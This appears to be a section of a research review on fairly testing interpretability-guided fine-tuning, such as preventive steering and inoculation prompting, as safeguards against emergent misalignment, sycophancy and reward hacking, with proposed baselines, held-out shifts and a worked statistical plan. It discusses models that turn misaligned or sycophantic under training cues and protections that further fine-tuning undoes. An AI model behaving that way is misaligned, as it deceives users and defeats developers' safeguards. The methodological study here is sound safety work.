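Researchers have done much less of this testing on preventive steering and concept ablation, and the existing tests don't show whether either method leaves conditional misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues left steering out because developers don't commonly use it in production. Riché and colleagues included both methods in an extended version of their cue tests and describe the conclusions as similar, but they discuss only inoculation prompting and adapters in detail.

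Some small experiments added an inoculation prompt at test time. The prompt usually brought out less of the unwanted trait after preventive steering than after inoculation prompting, though the two methods did about equally well in one experiment on reward hacking. This comparison is biased toward steering because the steered models, unlike the inoculated ones, never saw the prompt in training. The relevant cues for the steered models are the subject and format of the training data.

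Results for inoculation prompting can't fill the gap either, because Grant and colleagues found that it works by a different mechanism from preventive steering. Users can't type a steering vector or an adapter, which is a reason for optimism. But a prompt might push activations in the same direction as the vector did, and the harmful examples keep their recognizable format however the developer alters the activations. The models that Kaczér and colleagues steered while training them on insecure code would be natural ones to test. These models wrote insecure code about as often as unsteered models did but gave few misaligned answers to general questions, so their behavior already depended on context.

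## Baselines, selection rules and held-out shifts for a fair test

Each existing trial of interpretability-guided fine-tuning lacks something that the history of domain generalization suggests it needs. Kaczér and colleagues compared steering with simple alternatives but chose settings using the test questions, and the tests with training cues mostly left out steering. A fair test would combine the better parts of these studies. No source describes such a test in full, so the plan below is inferred from the evidence, except where a named source recommends a step.

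### Counting the information each method receives

A result should count as oracle selection if target data helped someone choose either the hyperparameters or the concept. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, sees that it gives malicious answers to general questions, computes a malice direction, trains again with preventive steering, and reports better answers to the same questions. The training data included none of these questions, but the developer chose malice as the concept because of the model's earlier answers to them.

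There is an upper limit on how much a choice of this kind can reveal. Picking one option out of $K$ conveys at most $\log_2 K$ bits:

$$\log_2 20\approx 4.3,\qquad \log_2 65{,}000\approx 16 .$$

The first figure applies to an oracle choice among DomainBed's 20 settings, and the second to picking one feature from a sparse autoencoder as large as the one Bhalla and colleagues used on preference data. The number of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. In Colored MNIST, one bit (whether to ignore color or shape) raises target accuracy by more than 50 points, because a developer who has it can train on grayscale images.

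A developer can choose the unwanted concepts without using the target shift by writing them down before training or deriving them from the training data. The developer can also use failures on a development shift, which is a shift set aside for tuning. If a concept came from a failure on the target, that target has become a development shift, and the developer needs a new target. A dated log of each choice, with the results people had seen when they made it, would let others check whether the target influenced the choice.

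### Knowledge that IRM never had

Supporters of the newer methods could object that the poor record of domain generalization doesn't apply to them, because IRM received only domain labels, while a concept direction identifies the unwanted feature directly. The record partly supports this objection, since group DRO did well on online comments when its groups also identified the unwanted feature directly. There is good reason to expect a well-chosen concept direction to beat plain fine-tuning.

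A win for interpretability-guided fine-tuning may show only that knowing the concept helps. On Colored MNIST, plain training on grayscale images scored about 6 points higher in the target domain than IRMv1. To test whether using the activations adds anything, researchers have to give the same knowledge to competing methods that don't use the activations, for example as a sentence in a prompt.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for tools that explain behavior. They collected unexpected behaviors of language models, measured whether edits to the prompt changed them, and asked AI agents to predict the results. Some agents read only the transcript, while others could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions, although all three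 had helped in earlier auditing tests on fine-tuned models. The tools' output usually described the feature of the prompt and the behavior, both of which were already clear from the transcript, but almost never indicated whether the feature caused the behavior.

Without the agents that read only the transcript, the cases where a tool helped could have been mistaken for evidence that the tools work. Most of the behaviors were fairly simple, so the tools may be more useful for more complex ones, such as deliberate deception. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that investigators state which information was visible in the transcript and which came only from a tool.

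If an interpretability tool discovered the unwanted concept, interpretability deserves separate credit for that discovery. The fair baseline is then a language model that reads the same training data and lists the unwanted concepts a model might learn from it. The tool's list and the language model's list should both be final before anyone sees results on the target.

### Baselines

The table lists the baselines a new method should have to beat. The list is an inference, though most entries come from earlier trials.

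| Baseline | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Tuned plain fine-tuning | Good tuning erased most of the published gains in domain generalization |
| Early stopping | The method may help only because it slows learning |
| KL penalty | Any limit on change may reduce the unwanted behavior |
| 5 percent interleaved ordinary data | It gave most of the protection in the trial by Kaczér and colleagues |
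| Prompt that names the concept | It uses the same knowledge without activations |
| Data filter that names the concept | It uses the same knowledge to remove the cause |
| Random direction of equal size | Any disturbance of the activations might have the same effect |

Early stopping needs more care than it usually gets. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) examined 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on math. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.76 points worse than keeping the last one (95 percent interval −1.32 to −0.22). In a subset of 60 runs, choosing by the accuracy of generated answers was 0.71 points better than choosing by loss, but only 0.01 points better than keeping the last checkpoint (interval −0.33 to +0.35).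 A replication on commonsense questions, with the protocol fixed before training, showed a similar pattern.

A new method could therefore appear to gain most of a point because the baseline's training stopped at the wrong time. Chang and colleagues conclude that claims to beat selection by validation loss and claims to beat the last checkpoint need separate evidence. They measured only accuracy, and an early checkpoint might still show less of an unwanted behavior, so the test should include both the last checkpoint of plain fine-tuning and the checkpoint that does best on the development shifts.

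The prompt and the filter should use the same description of the concept that the developer used to compute the direction. If the developer computed the direction from 500 pairs of flattering and plain answers, those pairs should also be available for building the filter, for instance by training an ordinary text classifier on them. The comparison should also include combinations of simple methods. Tagade and colleagues found that combining self-reports with inoculation prompting reduced misalignment under system prompts similar to the inoculation prompt.

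The random direction should have the same length as the concept direction and act at the same layer and strength. Each run should draw a new one, because a single random vector could overlap with something important by chance.

### Equal learning and equal tuning

A method can reduce an unwanted behavior by preventing the model from learning much at all. Suppose a model learns an intended task from data that also teach an unwanted habit, and four settings give these invented results:

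| Training | Accuracy on the intended task (%) | Unwanted behavior under a shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80 | 20 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 70 | 4 |
| Steering, strength 2 | 79 | 9 |
| Interleaving | 80 | 10 |

At strength 5, steering seems to beat interleaving by 6 points. If the developer requires at least 78 percent on the intended task, only strength 2 qualifies, and steering leads by only 1 point. The developer should set this requirement before tuning and apply it to every method. When the narrow behavior is harmful, as in most studies of emergent misalignment, researchers have to decide in advance whether keeping it counts as success.

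Each method should also get the same number of settings to try, so a test shouldn't compare twelve steering strengths with one inoculation prompt. Each setting takes a fairly similar amount of compute for these safeguards. Kaczér and colleagues report that a KL penalty and an inoculation prompt add almost no compute to training, that computing a steering vector took less than one GPU-hour, and that interleaving adds compute in proportion to the added data.

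Equal learning also doesn't rule out side effects on other behaviors. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* tested for these by fine-tuning three open models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy. During training, the matching vector was added at strengths from 0 to 3. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector at the highest strength cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, but the model still had a 77 percent hallucination rate. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, so a check of the model's abilities would have missed the change in refusals.

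That side effect was welcome, and it may have partly undone damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models refuse much less. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which varied by benchmark. In Qwen2.5-14B, one measure of harmful compliance fell from 67 to 61 percent while another rose from 42 to 59 percent. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* therefore recommends using several safety benchmarks. Each of its results comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be noise.

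### Freezing the settings

*VSPO* (2026) notes that the effects of steering can depend heavily on how researchers construct the vector, which layer they use and how strongly they steer. A developer should use development shifts to settle these choices and the list of concepts, then keep them fixed. The developer should also fix the instructions for the judge model, the score at which an answer counts as bad, and the rule for discarding failed runs. Zaveri recommends this separation between development and testing for selection rules, and the same reasoning applies to concept directions.

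Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?*, followed such a protocol in biology. They asked whether the internal representation of Geneformer, a model pretrained on gene activity, can predict how strongly a cell responds when researchers suppress one of its genes. They fixed their hypotheses, controls and predictors before running the tests that used them, and their protocol kept the outcomes of two outside experiments hidden until the end. As a control, they ran the same procedure on random vectors of the same dimension as the representation.

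Shoeibi and Yousefi agreed to interpret the outside results only if the representation first beat the random numbers on familiar data, because a failure to transfer would mean little if the representation had no predictive power to begin with. It did beat them, explaining 15 percent of the variance on held-out genes while the random numbers explained none. But in both outside experiments, its predictions correlated negatively with the outcomes, at −0.14 and −0.27. Another measure correlated positively in both. Researchers without a fixed plan could have made it their main result, but Shoeibi and Yousefi had listed it as secondary and reported it that way.

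Fine-tuning trials could begin with a similar step. Before testing a safeguard, the developer should show that plain fine-tuning produces the unwanted behavior and that the direction can steer the original model. If either check fails, a low rate of bad behavior at the end is not evidence for or against the safeguard.

### Internal measurements as selection criteria

Internal measurements might also help developers choose among trained models when they have no target data. A model that uses shape and one that uses background may score the same on familiar data but differ internally. Three lines of research are relevant to whether this can work.

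*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied almost exactly this problem, using 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore score perfectly on such strings by counting or by checking the nesting. Strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order, reveal which rule a model learned.

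Some attention heads, which determine the positions a transformer draws information from, distinguished the places where too many parentheses had closed. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head on familiar data, 96 percent mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The researchers measured predictions with the AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule gets a higher score than one that doesn't, with 0.5 being chance.

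| Predictor | AUC, settings seen before | AUC, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the hyperparameters were familiar, a developer could do better by using the model's depth and weight decay than by measuring its internals. The internal measurements were more useful for new settings. But the researchers had two advantages that a developer facing an unknown shift lacks: they knew the two candidate rules when they looked for the heads, and they fitted the attention statistics using models whose behavior on the new strings they had already measured.

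In the same study, one type of head predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, yet disabling the attention patterns in models with this type made them follow the rule more often. A feature can therefore predict a model's behavior and still be the wrong one to strengthen in training. Disabling attention changed accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6 points on average, so testing on that data would hardly have revealed the effect.

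In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's individual answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct says whether a price lies between two limits. They first located the part of its activations that carries an intermediate result, by copying that part from one prompt's run into another's and checking that the answer changed as expected. To test a new prompt, they copied the same part from its run into runs on several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If these runs then gave the new prompt's answer, the model was probably still using its usual method.

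On familiar prompts, an ordinary probe on the last token separated right answers from wrong ones better than the copying method did, with an AUC of 0.955 compared with 0.907. When the prices appeared in another currency, the probe's AUC fell to 0.627, while the copying method's fell only to 0.856. The researchers had tuned both methods on familiar data, and a developer who used that data to choose between them would have picked the one that did worse when the currency changed. The copying method was the best on eight of ten shifts.

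This is the strongest evidence that causal measurements can remain informative under a shift. But these measurements require a task whose internal steps researchers already understand at least partly, and nobody understands malice or flattery that way. Huang and colleagues also predicted which of one model's answers were right, and did not test whether the scores could identify the best of several fine-tuned models.

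A measure that predicts the gap between a model's training loss and its loss on the target data can still be a poor guide for choosing a model. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 48 networks on problems such as predicting the properties of molecules and proteins. On most tasks, a network's average squared activation on training examples correlated with this gap. But target loss is training loss plus the gap, so a model with a smaller gap can have a higher target loss. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20 has a target loss of 0.30, while one with a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.05 has a target loss of 0.40.

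On one protein dataset, choosing models by the internal measurement beat choosing them by validation in all 20 repetitions. But the chosen networks had collapsed. Typically 99.8 percent of their units were inactive, and they predicted nearly the same value for every protein, which happened to give a low error on that dataset. On another protein dataset, where validation scores were least informative, combining them with the internal measurement made the choice significantly worse. Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend comparing any such measurement with validation and simple baselines, and checking the chosen models for collapse. They would use the measurement only as an additional diagnostic until it beats validation.

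A language model that has become incoherent might similarly score low on a malice direction. The developer also shouldn't use the same direction to train a model and to select it. Preventive steering acts on the activations' component along that direction, so a low value afterwards may show only that the training objective worked, much as IRMv1's penalty could reach zero for a predictor that wasn't invariant.

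Other results are preliminary or cautionary. *Model-Centric Diagnostics* (2026) proposes choosing checkpoints by the gradient of an image classifier's last layer, but it checks the choices against accuracy on standard validation data, which is weak evidence about performance under a shift. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* found that the simplified models researchers use to explain a network generally matched its behavior less well on shifted data. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), detecting failures of generalization remains a significant challenge for interpretability.

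*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that will provide a more independent test. Participants receive an olympiad math problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. Their programs must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after the change. The programs may use activations, token probabilities or any other measurement, so methods that don't use the model's internals compete on equal terms. The organizers keep the 30 test problems private, limit the number of submissions and forbid extra labeled data for the types of change under test.

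In the organizers' trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on activations was right 58.4 percent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning was right 69.2 percent of the time. Both figures varied considerably between parts of the data. The organizers planned to publish the final leaderboard in December 2026. With about 240 test cases, a score near 60 percent has a margin of error of at least 6 points, so small differences between scores will mean little.

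For now, the evidence supports selecting fine-tuned models by their behavior on development shifts and using internal measurements to suggest what else to test.

### Held-out shifts

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends testing on several target domains. The shifts chosen below for fine-tuning are inferred from known failures.

| Held-out shift | Reason to include it |
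|---|---|
| New topics | The unwanted behavior may spread beyond the training subject |
| Reversed correlation | Only a target of this kind penalizes a shortcut clearly |
| Cues from the training data | Models that pass ordinary questions can fail when a prompt resembles the training data |
| Reinforcement learning | Steering that worked in supervised training blocked learning here |
| Further fine-tuning | Later training may undo the protection |
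| A shift chosen by an outsider | The developer can't have prepared for it |

The developer should test whether the safeguard's effect lasts through further fine-tuning, because customers and companies often train a fine-tuned model again. Kaczér and colleagues review work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty prevented emergent misalignment, but a little training without the penalty brought it back. A steered model could have the same weakness. The test should include two short training runs without the safeguard, one on harmless data and one on a few of the original examples.

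Steering may not always block reinforcement learning. *VSPO* builds steering into training and uses the resulting variation to shape the model's behavior.

After the developer has frozen the settings, an outsider should choose the last shift, run the test, and return only the scores. If the developer changes the method after seeing the scores, that shift becomes a development shift and the outsider has to find another. The outsider should know the purpose of the training but not which safeguard produced which model, since someone who knows that a model was steered against malice might avoid or favor questions about malice.

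### A worked plan

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 6,000 tax questions. In each one, the user states a belief, and the answer says whether it is correct. The belief is correct in 90 percent of the examples, so the model could get 90 percent of the answers right by always agreeing with the user. Before training, the developer writes down the intended task, which is to judge the tax question, and the unwanted concept, which is agreement regardless of the facts. The developer also computes an agreement direction from separate examples.

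The two development shifts are tax questions and pension questions in which half of the stated beliefs are wrong. A separate test measures the intended task, using tax questions that state no belief. Plain fine-tuning scores 80 percent on this test, and every method must score at least 78 percent.

The developer tries 12 settings for each of the six methods that need tuning (plain fine-tuning, the KL penalty, interleaving, the prompt, the filter and steering), for a total of 72 runs. For steering, the developer tries four strengths at each of three layers, and for the prompt, 12 wordings. Interleaving keeps its share at 5 percent but varies the data and the learning rate. The developer then trains the best three settings of each method three more times, which adds 54 runs and reduces the chance of picking a setting that did well by luck. Early stopping uses checkpoints saved during plain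 fine-tuning, and the random direction uses the layer and strength chosen for steering.

Next, the developer freezes one setting per method and names the strongest rival to steering, say interleaving. The main comparison is between these two methods. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers about the user's belief, averaged equally over the six held-out shifts.

The number of final runs depends on how much the results vary from one run to the next. Suppose the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 2 points and the developer wants to detect a difference $\delta$ of 2 points. With a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size), the usual approximation gives

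$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 4\times 7.84}{4}\approx 15.7,$$

or about 16 runs per method. An exact calculation for a t-test gives 17, because the developer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. A difference of 1 point would need about 63 runs per method. The two best safeguards in the trial of the 7B model by Kaczér and colleagues differed by about 0.2 points, and detecting that would take some 1,570 runs each if the standard deviation were 2 points. Rates that close to zero probably vary less, so the true number may be lower.

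Steering and interleaving therefore get 17 runs each. The other four tuned methods and the random direction need only a rough check, so they get five each. This makes 59 final runs and 185 in total. Reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning each require a second, shorter stage for all 59 final models. Every test uses 1,000 questions. At an error rate of 10 percent, 1,000 independent questions add a standard error of about 0.9 points, while 100 would add 3 points, which is more than the assumed standard deviation.

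If steering averages 12.0 percent wrong answers and interleaving 14.5, the difference is 2.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.1 to 3.9, so steering clearly beats its strongest rival. If the difference is 1.0 point, the interval is −0.4 to 2.4, which establishes neither a win nor a tie. If the developer had defined a tie beforehand as a difference of less than 2 points, 17 runs per method would confirm a tie about four times in five when the methods were equal.

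The developer shouldn't decide on the average alone. They could also require that steering be no more than 5 points worse than interleaving on any shift, and that scores on three safety benchmarks change by no more than 3 points. These limits are examples and would depend on how the model is used.

The 17 runs measure how much results vary with randomness in training. They can't be used to predict how steering would do on other shifts because, as Zaveri points out, more random seeds do not create more target domains. If two equal methods each had an even chance of winning on any shift, one or the other would win all six about 3 percent of the time and at least five about 22 percent of the time. Winning five of the six would therefore be weak evidence about a seventh shift, however many runs each win was based on.

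### Cheaper substitutes for large models

Most developers could not afford 185 training runs for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The most expensive parts are the repeated runs, the full search over settings and the separate reinforcement learning trials. The substitutes suggested here are inferences, and each one weakens the conclusion.

The developer could run the whole plan on a small model, then train the large one three times with each of the two leading methods. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 percent interval for the difference would be about ±4.5 points, so only a large advantage would be detectable. Skipping the large model would be risky, because some rankings changed between the 7B and 32B models that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

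Pairing can save runs at any size. If both methods use the same random seeds and order of examples, some of the random variation affects them equally and cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired results, about ten pairs would be needed instead of 17 runs per method. The developer can estimate the correlation on the small model. Checkpoints from one run can't replace separate runs, because they share starting weights and most of their training.

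LoRA takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, but the choice between them substantially changed misalignment rates in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. At least one comparison should therefore use the training method the developer plans to use for the final model. For reinforcement learning, a short trial on a smaller model can reveal a failure as large as the one in math, but not a subtle one.

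The remaining requirements take little extra compute, even for the largest models. A log of choices, frozen settings and an outsider's test questions require no additional training. The two baselines, a prompt that names the concept and a random direction, take one more run each. A developer who can do only a few runs should keep these two baselines and interleaving, and report the result as unresolved if the differences are small.
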